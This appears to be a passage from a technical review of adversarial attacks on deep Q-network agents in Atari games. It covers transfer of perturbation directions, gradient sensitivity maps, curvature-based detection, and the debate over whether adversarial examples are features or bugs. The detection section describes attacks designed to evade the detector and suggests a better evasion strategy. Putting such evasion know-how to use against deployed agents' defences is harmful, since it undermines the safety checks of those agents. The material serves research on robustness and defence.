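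Korkmaz tested whether directions carry over between versions of the DQN. She computed them on a dueling double DQN with prioritized replay and added them to the observations of four kinds of agent in Pong, with and without dueling layers and with and without prioritized replay. A direction from Pong had an impact of 1.0 on all four, and one from another game had an impact between 0.97 and 1.00. She concludes that the different architectures share non-robust features.

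That conclusion is hard to draw from these four agents. Prioritized replay changes the order in which a network receives its training data, not its architecture. The dueling design changes only the last layers, so all four networks process pixels with the same kind of filters. It is also easy to make an agent fail completely at Pong. An agent that holds the paddle at the top of the screen and one that holds it at the bottom both lose nearly every point, so an impact of 1.0 in two networks doesn't mean that the perturbation affected them the same way.

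*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses perturbation masks as fingerprints to detect stolen agents. If a suspect agent responds to a mask with the same actions as the original agent, it is probably a copy. Tekgul and Asokan found masks that work on one network and its copies but not on independently trained networks. In Pong, a copied DQN that had trained for another 200 episodes still chose the same action as the original in 90% of the masked frames.

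Those masks were selected for not transferring, so they show only that some harmful directions are specific to one network. A separate test for false accusations is more relevant because its masks were computed without that requirement. Tekgul and Asokan computed masks on one of several DQNs trained independently on Pong, allowing changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. The network whose ordinary play was most similar to that of the source network took the same action as the source in 37% of the masked frames, while the others did so in 1% on average. Agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization agreed in 56% of the frames, so the results for one algorithm may not hold for another.

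Two DQNs can both lose badly while pressing different buttons. Some of Pong's buttons also do the same thing, so low agreement may exaggerate the difference in how the paddles move. Still, if the mask had reversed one feature that all these networks used in the same way, they should have made similar mistakes more often. Directions that disturb many Pong networks but push them towards different actions could explain both teams' results.

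### What a shared direction could mean

Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to correlated non-robust features in the training environments, which any network trained on them learns to use. Atari games do share visual traits, such as small bright shapes on plain backgrounds, and shrinking every frame to 84 by 84 pixels leaves similar traces in all of them. But a non-robust feature shared by two games would have to help predict the Q-learning target in both. Her experiments measure how much harm a direction does when an attacker adds it, not whether the pattern predicts anything in ordinary frames.

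The networks may also share a bias because they share a design. In the standard DQN, the first layer moves each filter across the picture four pixels at a time, so a pattern that repeats every four pixels produces the same response at every position. Networks built this way might be sensitive to such patterns whichever game they learn. Two tests could help separate this explanation from a property of the games, though Korkmaz ran neither. One would take a direction from an untrained network of the same design, and the other would add a direction taken from another network to a network without these filters.

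The third possibility starts from simple arithmetic. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, $w \cdot x + b$. If the attacker adds the same mask δ to every frame, the unit computes

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) + b = w \cdot x + (b + w \cdot \delta)$$

If no pixel is clipped at black or white, a fixed mask $\delta$ adds the same amount, $w \cdot \delta$, to a first-layer unit's sum in every frame, which is equivalent to changing that layer's biases. The effect on later layers can still vary, because units output zero when their sums are negative, and which units are active depends on the frame. But in a game whose frames are nearly identical, most of the same units stay active, so the mask adds a roughly constant amount to each Q-value. In many frames, the agent then picks the action whose Q-value increases the most.

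This constant offset would explain the push towards one action in JamesBond, and it resembles the hypothesis of Hussenot and colleagues. The false-accusation test also fits this explanation. At the largest size that Tekgul and Asokan tried, 0.5 per pixel, the agreement between the source and the most similar DQN averaged 0.40 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Complete agreement in four runs and none in the other six would give these figures, as could happen if each network repeated a single action throughout a run. A mask of that size would be easy to see, so this result is weak evidence about faint perturbations.

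TimePilot fits the offset explanation least well. Its changed decisions were spread across many different actions, and a fixed elastic-net direction did less damage than a fresh one (0.52 compared with 0.82).

An offset could also be compatible with either of the other explanations, since it describes how a fixed mask changes the Q-values but doesn't explain why the network's weights respond to that pattern. They might respond because the pattern predicted reward during training, because the filters favour it, or because training never corrected the random weights on pixels that hardly change. In the first case, adding the mask should have less effect on frames where the pattern is already strong and favours the action in question, and removing the pattern from ordinary frames should make the Q-values less accurate. In the last case, removing it should make no difference.

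## Maps of the pixels to which Q-values are most sensitive

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) combines the gradients from all the frames an agent visits into a single pattern with the same shape as the input. Displayed as an image, this pattern shows where on the screen the agent is most sensitive. Fixed masks show only how much a pattern of pixel changes lowers the score.

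### From gradients to a map

For one frame, Korkmaz defines the most sensitive direction as the perturbation of a given length that opens the widest gap between the new highest Q-value and the Q-value of the old greedy action. Finding it exactly would take a search in every frame, so she approximates it with a gradient. Her agents are double DQNs with dueling layers and prioritized replay, and each map uses the frames from ten episodes:

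1. In each frame, calculate the gradient $g_i$ of the cost $-\log p_{a^*}$, the same cost that Huang and colleagues use in their attack. The gradient has one number per input and points in the direction that weakens the preference for the greedy action fastest.
2. Multiply the gradient by itself to get the outer product $g_i g_i^\top$, a table with a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the product of two of the gradient's numbers.
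3. Average these tables over all $n$ frames to get a matrix $\mathcal{L}$.
4. Find the leading eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}$, which is the pattern $z$ of length 1 with the largest average squared overlap with the gradients:

$$\mathcal{G} = \underset{\|z\|_2 = 1}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z \cdot g_i)^2$$

A picture with two pixels and a run of two frames is enough to see what the squaring does. Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) in the first frame and (−1, −2) in the second. Their average is (0.5, −0.5), which is small because the two mostly cancel. The outer products don't cancel:

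$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), with an average squared overlap of 4.5, so the map weights both pixels equally. Its negative, (−0.71, −0.71), has the same overlap, so the overall sign of a map is arbitrary.

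The map therefore does not show how to construct a harmful mask. In the example, adding a small amount of (0.71, 0.71) to both frames weakens the preference for the greedy action in the first frame and strengthens it by the same amount in the second. For image classifiers, *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves a theorem to explain why a similar eigenvector changes the label of many images at once, but it takes its gradients only from images that the classifier puts in one class. Korkmaz's matrix mixes frames with different greedy actions, so a pattern that pushes one frame away from "up" may push another towards it. Even for classifiers, *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) warns that the leading eigenvector may be inefficient as a perturbation because the cost function is nonlinear, and recalculates it after each of several small steps.

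### How much two maps agree

Two runs of the same agent produce different frames, and so somewhat different maps. Korkmaz measures their agreement with the feature correlation quotient. For a reference run $S$ and another run $S'$, let $M_S(z)$ be the average squared overlap between a pattern $z$ and the gradients of the reference run. The quotient is

$$\Lambda(S', S) = \frac{M_S(\mathcal{G}_{S'})}{M_S(\mathcal{G}_S)}$$

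The numerator uses the other run's map as the pattern. The denominator uses the reference run's own map, which gives the largest overlap possible for a pattern of length 1, so the quotient lies between 0 and 1.

In a second run of the example, the gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The map for this run is (1, 0), which contains only the first pixel. This map's overlap with the first run's gradients is 2.5, so the quotient is 2.5/4.5, or about 0.56. With the second run as the reference, the quotient is 1.25/2, or about 0.63, so the measure is not symmetric.

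The quotient is at least the squared cosine of the angle between the two maps. A quotient of 0.49 therefore means that the maps are at least 45 degrees apart, while a quotient of 0.99 means only that they are at least 5 degrees apart. With 28,224 inputs, a random pattern would have a quotient very close to zero unless the gradients were spread very evenly over all directions.

The table below gives the quotients for ordinarily trained agents. In the first row, neither run is altered. In the other rows, an attack or an image transformation alters every frame of the second run. DeepFool, the only attack not introduced earlier, repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and moves the input to the nearest point where the output changes.

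| Second run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Nesterov momentum attack | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Elastic-net | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| JPEG compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
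| Perspective change | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Two unaltered runs agree almost perfectly in Freeway, where the agent can only move up or down and the cars keep to their lanes. Agreement between unaltered runs is still high in BankHeist and RoadRunner, and all nine alterations lower it by much more than two unaltered runs differ from each other. Korkmaz concludes that the alterations themselves change the set of sensitive directions.

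Pong is harder to interpret because even clean runs agree poorly with each other. The cause is more likely to be a few frames dominating the average than several equally strong patterns, which would keep the quotient near 1 whichever of them the second run picked out. Korkmaz does not rescale the gradients, so a frame whose gradient is ten times as long as another's counts a hundred times as much, and two runs may contain different frames of this kind. JPEG compression gives the same quotient as a clean run, and the perspective change gives one only slightly lower (0.43). The falls to 0.08 under blur and 0.04 under Carlini–Wagner are too large to be noise, but even the maps from two clean runs have little in common.

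The ranking of the attacks by how much they change the map varies between games. Carlini–Wagner hardly changes the map in Freeway but changes it more than any other attack in RoadRunner and Pong. Korkmaz suggests that the differences could help identify which attack is under way. That would require separate reference values for each game and enough consecutive frames to calculate a map.

The quotient could also fall because Korkmaz collects the altered frames while the agent plays on them, and an agent that plays worse reaches different positions. In Pong, a losing agent sees many more frames in which the ball has already passed its paddle, and the map from those frames could differ even if the alteration had no direct effect on the gradients. Applying the alteration to frames already collected from a clean run would keep the positions fixed.

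Rotation and perspective changes also move every object on the screen, while the quotient compares the maps pixel by pixel. If a network responds to the paddle in both runs but the paddle is a few pixels further left in one of them, the two maps may barely overlap. The quotient under rotation can therefore be low even when the network is sensitive to the same object as before.

These transformations also lower the agent's score. Korkmaz describes them as imperceptible, based on a measure that compares an image network's internal responses to the original and altered images. Sun and colleagues, who developed the SHIFT attack, dispute this. They find that a model trained on normal play reconstructs the transformed frames with high error, and conclude that the frames lie outside the agent's training distribution. The blur and rotation rows probably reflect the agent's response to unfamiliar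 images more than a hidden weakness.

### The paddle strip in Pong

In Pong, the map from unaltered play is strongest in the strip where the agent's paddle moves up and down to meet the ball. The values are positive in the centre of this strip and negative along its boundary. JPEG-compressed frames produce a similar map with the signs reversed, but the overall sign is arbitrary, so this difference has no meaning. The opposite signs at the centre and boundary mean that the choice of action is sensitive to the brightness of the centre relative to its surroundings, which is roughly what distinguishes a paddle from the background.

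The height of the agent's own paddle is a causal game variable, and it would be surprising if a pattern unrelated to the game lined up with the paddle's path. The map therefore seems to suggest that the network responds to a relevant part of the image. But the ball also arrives in this strip, so the map can't separate sensitivity to the paddle from sensitivity to the ball, or to any bright spot near the right edge.

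A gradient also measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed, regardless of how much the pixel does change during play. Suppose the network has a gradient of 10 at a background pixel that is always black, and a gradient of 1 at a pixel that the paddle covers half the time. In a map of squared gradients, the black pixel outweighs the other by 100 to 1, although it has never influenced a decision.

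*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses a method by Hilton that corrects for this. The method combines the gradient outer products with the pixel covariance, which measures how much each pixel varies and which pixels vary together. In the two-pixel example, multiplying each squared gradient by the pixel's variance gives 0 for the black pixel and 0.25 for the other. If every pixel varied equally and independently, the method would give the same leading pattern as Korkmaz's.

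Lintunen and Machado apply the method to learned features instead of Q-values. These features change slowly during play, and the agent derives its intermediate goals from them. In Freeway, the maps showed that one version of the network had a feature that followed the two slowest cars, which the agent can't influence. After Lintunen and Machado added a training objective that favours information about the agent's own actions, the corresponding feature followed the agent's vertical position.

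The gradient alone is the right map for finding where an agent is vulnerable, because an attacker can change a pixel that is always black as easily as any other. The weighted map is better for finding what drives the agent's decisions in ordinary play. Computing both for the same DQN would show how much of its sensitivity lies in pixels that rarely vary.

Because the cost function uses a softmax, which depends only on the differences between Q-values, the map also misses any input that raises all of them equally. In a dueling DQN, it therefore leaves out the whole value stream, which estimates how good the situation is. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) mapped each stream of a dueling double DQN on Seaquest and found that the value stream was more sensitive to the divers the player had collected. Korkmaz's method would miss this sensitivity.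 The same paper describes plain gradient maps of single Seaquest frames as very noisy, which is a good reason to combine many frames.

Frames with a clear best action also contribute less to the matrix. In the decisive Pong moment described earlier, when only "up" saves the point, the probabilities of the other five actions sum to 0.50. When all six actions have equal Q-values, they sum to 0.83. For equally steep Q-values, the decisive frame therefore adds only about a third as much. In games with larger Q-value gaps, such frames would add almost nothing, although mistakes there do the most harm.

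Studies of other networks give some support for using gradients to see what a network has learned. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) compared the average gradient outer product with the matrix formed from the first layer's weights, and found a correlation above 0.97 in a variety of classification tasks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) adds that the match is usually high but imperfect, and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. A DQN's first layer applies the same small filters everywhere on the screen, so it can't favor one strip over another. The emphasis on the paddle's path must come from the later layers or from what appears along that path.

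Even a map that matched the weights perfectly would show only which patterns the network amplifies, not whether they help the agent play, because a network also amplifies patterns that training has failed to correct. Testing whether the agent relies on an object requires changing the object and observing what the agent does.

### Using curvature to detect perturbed frames

The maps use the slope of the cost function. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) uses its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, to tell perturbed frames from clean ones.

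The simpler detector adds a little random noise to a frame and measures how much the cost function changes. The average change differed clearly between clean and perturbed frames, so the cost function must be noticeably curved even over such short distances. If it were linear, the average change would be zero for both kinds of frame, and only the spread could differ.

The main detector measures this bending directly. It takes a small step $\eta$ along the sign of the gradient, and compares the cost there with the cost that a straight line would predict:

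$$\ell(s) = J(s + \eta) - \left[ J(s) + \nabla J(s) \cdot \eta \right]$$

Here $J$ is the cost relative to the greedy action in the frame $s$ that the network receives. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the mean and standard deviation of $\ell$ during clean play, then flag any frame whose $\ell$ is too many standard deviations from the mean. The detector needs one gradient and two network evaluations per frame, and no examples of attacks.

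In clean frames, $\ell$ is negative and varies little, which means the cost rises less than its slope predicts. In perturbed frames, $\ell$ is higher. The negative values come from the nonlinearity of the network, because with linear Q-values, as in the earlier model, the cost never bends downwards and $\ell$ can't be negative.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute the difference to how an attacker finds a perturbation. Suppose the attacker minimises the cost of the desired action plus a penalty for distance from the true frame, and stops at a local minimum. They prove that the downward curvature of the cost at that point cannot exceed the upward curvature of the penalty. Otherwise the total would curve downwards, and the attacker could reduce it by moving further. Clean frames have no such limit, because training adjusts the weights rather than the pixels.

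The proof limits the curvature at perturbed frames, but the evidence that the curvature is more negative at clean frames is experimental. In image classification, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) had already used the sign of the curvature of the boundary between classes to distinguish original from perturbed images very accurately.

The same argument casts doubt on the map built from frames altered by Carlini–Wagner attacks. These attacks minimise roughly the sum of a cost and a penalty on the distance between the original and altered frames. At the minimum, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so if the penalty is the squared distance, the gradient of the cost points in exactly the opposite direction to the perturbation. The map may therefore largely show the perturbations, which could explain the distinct signature that Korkmaz sees in it.

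### Detection rates and evasion

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detector on double DQNs in seven games, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags 1% of clean frames. In every game, it caught more than 99% of the frames perturbed with the fast gradient sign method. The table shows the percentages it caught for other attacks. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed the attack in the last row to evade the detector.

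| Attack | RiverRaid | RoadRunner | Alien | Seaquest | Boxing | Pong | Robotank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 86.5 | 100 | 95.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.0 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 71.3 |
| Elastic-net | 77.7 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 68.7 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, evading | 65.0 | 84.9 | 44.5 | 38.1 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 65.7 |

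An older detector for image classifiers, which measures how noise changes the odds between classes, caught 2.8% of the Carlini–Wagner frames in Pong, compared with 85% for the curvature detector.

The theory best fits the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks, since both explicitly balance loss against distance, but these attacks are the hardest to detect. The fast gradient sign method is the easiest to detect, although it takes only one step and does not minimise anything. Perhaps the size of the perturbation matters more than how close the attacker comes to a minimum, because a smaller change may leave the region around the frame closer to normal.

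A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for an agent that makes about fifteen decisions a second, because the detector would raise a false alarm roughly every seven seconds of clean play. If an attacker perturbed only a few decisive frames, as Qu and colleagues did in Breakout, the resulting alarms could be mistaken for false ones. The agent also can't learn from an alarm which action was correct.

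The evading attacks use two strategies. In feature matching, the attacker makes the network's outputs for the perturbed frame resemble those for a clean frame with a different greedy action. This reduced the older detector's detection rate to below 2%, but the curvature detector still caught 86% to 99% of the frames. The more successful strategy adds $\ell$ to the Carlini–Wagner objective, so the attacker searches for a small perturbation with a low $\ell$. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran up to 30,000 iterations and searched over the attack's settings, but kept only settings that preserved at least 90% of the attack's effect on the agent's performance.

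They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between fooling the agent and evading the detector. The attack became less effective as it became harder to detect, but in Seaquest almost 62% of the perturbed frames escaped detection while the attack kept at least 90% of its effect. An attack that evades the detector better may also exist, because the detector flags values of $\ell$ too far from the clean mean in either direction. An attacker should therefore aim for the mean, whereas this attack pushes $\ell$ as low as it can.

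The curvature difference shows that most perturbed frames are not simply ordinary frames that call for another action. If a perturbation only added what a clean "down" frame contains, the cost should curve the same way around both frames. Feature matching makes the Q-values resemble those of a clean "down" frame, but the detector still flags most of the resulting frames, so the resemblance does not extend to the surrounding inputs.

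The difference is weaker evidence about what the perturbation contains, because any search that ends at a local minimum of the attacker's objective limits the downward curvature there, whether the search added a pattern that predicts reward or exploited an error in the Q-values. A perturbation can also do harm without unusual curvature, as the undetected frames in Seaquest show.

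## Whether the sensitive directions are predictive features or errors of approximation

Korkmaz argued in 2022 that sensitive directions are non-robust features, meaning patterns that help a DQN play but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. They could also be errors of approximation, where the Q-values change steeply for reasons unrelated to the game. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because a better-fitted network would make fewer errors, but any network trained only for accuracy would still tend to use helpful patterns. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where correct labels make the question easier to test.

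### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that helps to classify ordinary pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Give every training image the label of the next class in a fixed order, so that all cats become "deer".
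3. Perturb each image until the classifier agrees with the wrong label. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about two grey steps per input if it is spread evenly.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the perturbed images and wrong labels, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

Every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A classifier trained on it still labelled 43.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a second version, with wrong labels picked at random, accuracy was 63.3%. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the two versions reached 64.4% and 87.9%.

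The fixed order makes the first version the stronger evidence. Had the classifier learned from the visible cats, it would have called cats "deer" in the test as well, but only 16.2% of its answers followed this shifted pattern. It must have learned about real deer from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which a robustly trained classifier produced the perturbations. The new classifier then gave the correct label for 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label for 65.5%, so it relies on visible features when the perturbations carry no strong signal.

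Goh (2019) measured a weakness of the random version in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the new class, and a classifier can learn from this. Using only ten provably robust features, Goh reached 23.5% accuracy with the randomly labelled set. He compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet result, but the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than he suggests. With the fixed order, the same features gave 6.8%, worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

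### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fool one classifier but not ten others trained on the same data, then repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The table gives the new classifier's percentage accuracy on unaltered images, measured against the correct labels ("correct") or the shifted labels ("shifted").

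| Perturbation | Fools its target | Fools a fresh network | Correct | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, capped per pixel | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, capped per pixel | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, capped in length | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, capped in length | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their target almost every time, but a classifier trained on them learned only the visible features. A network can therefore have errors that an attacker can exploit but that don't correspond to predictive features of the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that removing the errors would leave the useful non-robust features in place. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations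 neither transfer to other networks nor give a classifier non-robust features to learn, which supports the link between transfer and features.

Nakkiran built an even simpler case, telling all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network that he trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, and fitting the wrong labels then made its output change sharply with small changes in the input.

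Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a classifier briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled each with the classifier's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace describes this as distillation, in which a network's answers pass on what it has learned, even when they are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can only recover useful features if the old one had them. They add that Nakkiran's dataset also consists of the old network's answers, yet a new network learns nothing from it.

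### Useful for one kind of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that the patterns predict labels but doubt that they contain real information about the images. They built one version of CIFAR-10 with only the features of an ordinary classifier and another with only those of a robust one. They trained networks on each version, both with labels and with three methods that need none: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned, as a share of its accuracy with networks trained on the original images.

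For the worst of the four methods, this share was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. The original experiments, which used only labels, gave 0.854 and 0.823. Perturbations transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

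This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it, because a pattern can separate cats from deer without helping to fill in a missing patch. But it makes extending the claim to DQNs risky, because Q-learning is another way of learning and may not favour the same kind of pattern.

### Many features in few units

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in a layer. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$. The network's reading of feature $j$ is then

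$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

When features have overlapping directions, the reading for one feature includes interference from the others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with the direction for the ball's height, raising each of them by 0.01 shifts the height reading by 0.1, although no single change is noticeable.

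Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to attack when they represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. They used toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. When features were active more rarely, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack, except where the features formed opposite pairs. Training on perturbed inputs reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image network, so as a proxy they measured how well a second network could rebuild the first one's activity from a few features at a time. The activity of robust networks was easier to rebuild, which is consistent with superposition causing the vulnerability but does not rule out other causes.

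In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best perturbation for small networks from the overlaps between their features. Projected gradient descent found perturbations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the transfer of perturbations between networks rose from 5% to 98%. The paper describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for fragility.

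Superposition falls between the two original positions. The attacker moves individually useful features, but the harm comes from overlaps between them that have no meaning in the data. Gorton and Lewis use this to explain the relabelling result, arguing that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also connects the accounts, finding that robust training makes networks drop features and that the dropped features interfere more than the ones the networks keep.

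Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues tested DQNs. A DQN's last hidden layer has 512 units and feeds at most 18 Q-values, so a lack of dimensions does not force the actions' directions to overlap, as it can in a classifier with more classes than units. Any such overlap would have to be among the features inside the network, such as those for the ball, the paddles and the many positions each can take.

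### What changes without labels

For a DQN, a feature is useful if it helps predict the Q-learning target. Part of that target is the network's own estimate, so a meaningless pattern can look useful.

Suppose a faint speckle is visible throughout some episodes and absent from others, is unrelated to reward, and raises every Q-value by 0.1 because of the random starting weights. The training target for a speckled frame includes the target network's estimate for the next frame, discounted by 0.99. That estimate contains the same error of 0.1, so the speckle predicts the training target, and training keeps a response of 0.099. If the network fits its training targets fully before each refresh of the target network, the error shrinks by 1% per refresh and takes about 69 refreshes to halve.

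An error that favours one action should disappear sooner. Every action in a speckled frame leads to another speckled frame, so the targets for all the actions contain the same error. Once the network has learned the target for each action, the difference between them is gone. But the agent mostly takes its greedy action, so the other actions' Q-values are corrected less often. Harmful errors are likely in those Q-values, since only differences between Q-values can flip an action.

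Training a DQN is close to Wallace's distillation, because the network keeps learning from the outputs of an older copy of itself. A test of whether a pattern is useful should therefore check how well it predicts the rewards that actually followed, not the training target, which depends on those outputs.

The data are different too, because a DQN learns from its own play. If an agent always returns the serve in the same way, the height of its own paddle predicts where the ball will go next. This pattern holds while the agent keeps playing that way, but fails once an attack makes it play differently. Targets are also noisy, since the same frame can have different targets at different stages of training. Nakkiran's example with black and white images shows how fitting noise can make a network's output change sharply with small changes in its input, though a DQN with a large replay memory may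 never fit its targets that closely.

Goh pointed out a further problem with the definition of a non-robust feature, which is that it includes features that combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. An example is a network's estimate of the ball's height plus 1,000 times the brightness of a pixel that is always black. In every real frame the sum equals the estimate, so it is just as useful, but changing the pixel by 0.001 moves the sum by 1. The definition therefore counts the sum as a non-robust feature, although by any ordinary standard it is an error. Engstrom and colleagues answer that their relabelling result excludes this case for classifiers, because if the features were of this kind, the perturbations would have altered only the useless part and the new classifier would have learned nothing from them.

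### A relabelling experiment for a DQN

None of the attack studies described so far ran a relabelling experiment on a DQN. In Pong it could work like this:

1. Let a trained DQN play with enough random moves that it also loses rallies, and store each frame with the discounted reward that actually followed.
2. Pair each frame from a rally that the agent won with one from a rally that it lost.
3. Perturb each frame, within a small epsilon, until its Q-values match those of its partner.
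4. Train a new network of a different design to predict the partner's reward from the perturbed frame.
5. Compare the new network's predictions with the real rewards on unaltered frames.

If the perturbations contain patterns that correlate with reward, the new network's predictions should rise and fall with the real rewards. If they contain only errors of the first DQN, the new network will learn from the visible ball and paddles, which are now paired with the wrong rewards, and its predictions should fall when the real rewards rise. The new network should have a different design because two networks with the same filters might share the same errors.

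This version tests the information in the Q-values about how good a situation is. To test the choice of action, the experimenter would perturb each frame so that the DQN's choice changes from "up" to "down", "down" to "stay" or "stay" to "up", train a new network to predict the changed action, and let it play on clean frames. The result would be easier to interpret, because the new network would either win or lose points. But it would show only that the perturbations contain the features the first DQN uses to choose its actions, which may not be the features that lead to reward.

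Perturbations that fool one DQN but not others would be a good control. Tekgul and Asokan already make such masks for their fingerprints, and if Nakkiran's result carries over, a new network should learn nothing useful from them. The existence of these masks suggests that DQNs have errors of the kind Nakkiran found, but it doesn't show how much of the damage from ordinary perturbations comes from such errors.

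### Does a shift towards one action show a feature?

Korkmaz's evidence for non-robust features in DQNs is that perturbing observations along a fixed direction shifts which actions the network chooses. In JamesBond, for example, a third of the changed decisions went to action 12. Such a shift is evidence of a feature only if it would be less likely in a network that used no such feature.

The linear model shows that it would not be. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs that are always black and keep their random starting weights, changing each input by 0.001 could shift an action gap by 0.2. If the attacker gives each change the sign of that input's weight for action $b$, then $b$ gains a similar amount on every other action in every frame, because the other actions' weights have unrelated signs. With gaps like Seaquest's average of 0.04, the agent then takes action $b$ almost all the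 time. The shift is stronger than any that Korkmaz measured, yet the pattern has never appeared in a frame or helped to predict anything.

Her own proof about linear policies leads to the same result, because it does not require the harmful direction to predict anything in ordinary states.

The way she computes a direction also makes a shift likely. Both of her attack methods search for a small change that gives another action the highest Q-value in one frame, so the direction also favours that action in similar frames. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, a switch from one particular action to another stood out, and Korkmaz takes this to mean that the feature moves the decision from the first action to the second. The same pattern would appear if the agent simply chose the first action most often, because more of the changed decisions would then start from that action than from any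 other.

A direct test would apply the definition of Ilyas and colleagues to clean frames. For a direction $v$ that favours action $b$, the experimenter would measure two quantities in each frame. The first is $f = v \cdot x$, the strength of the pattern, shifted so that its average over frames is zero. The second is $y$, which is +1 if $b$ really is the best action and −1 otherwise. The emulator can replay a saved game with each action in turn, so $y$ need not depend on the Q-values. The feature is useful if the average of $y \cdot f$ is clearly above zero. In the example with the black inputs, $f$ is zero in every frame, so the direction fails the test. A failure would be less conclusive than a success, because a direction could also work through a combination of patterns that $v \cdot x$ misses.

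Korkmaz has also found that the sensitive directions depend on how the agent is trained. In *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, she reports that robust training removes one set of non-robust features and creates another that is specific to that training. This is hard to reconcile with her 2022 conclusion that the directions come from the learning environment. A pattern that appears only under one training method more likely comes from the method than from a regularity in the game, although the method could also lead the network to use a different regularity.

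### Two routes to a wrong action

Whatever a perturbation contains, it can change the action in two ways. It can change the network's estimate of a game variable, so that the agent acts sensibly for a ball that is somewhere else, as the fake ball in Pong may have done. Or it can leave that estimate intact and raise the value of the wrong action by some other path. The route is a separate question from whether the perturbation is a feature or an error, and all four combinations are possible:

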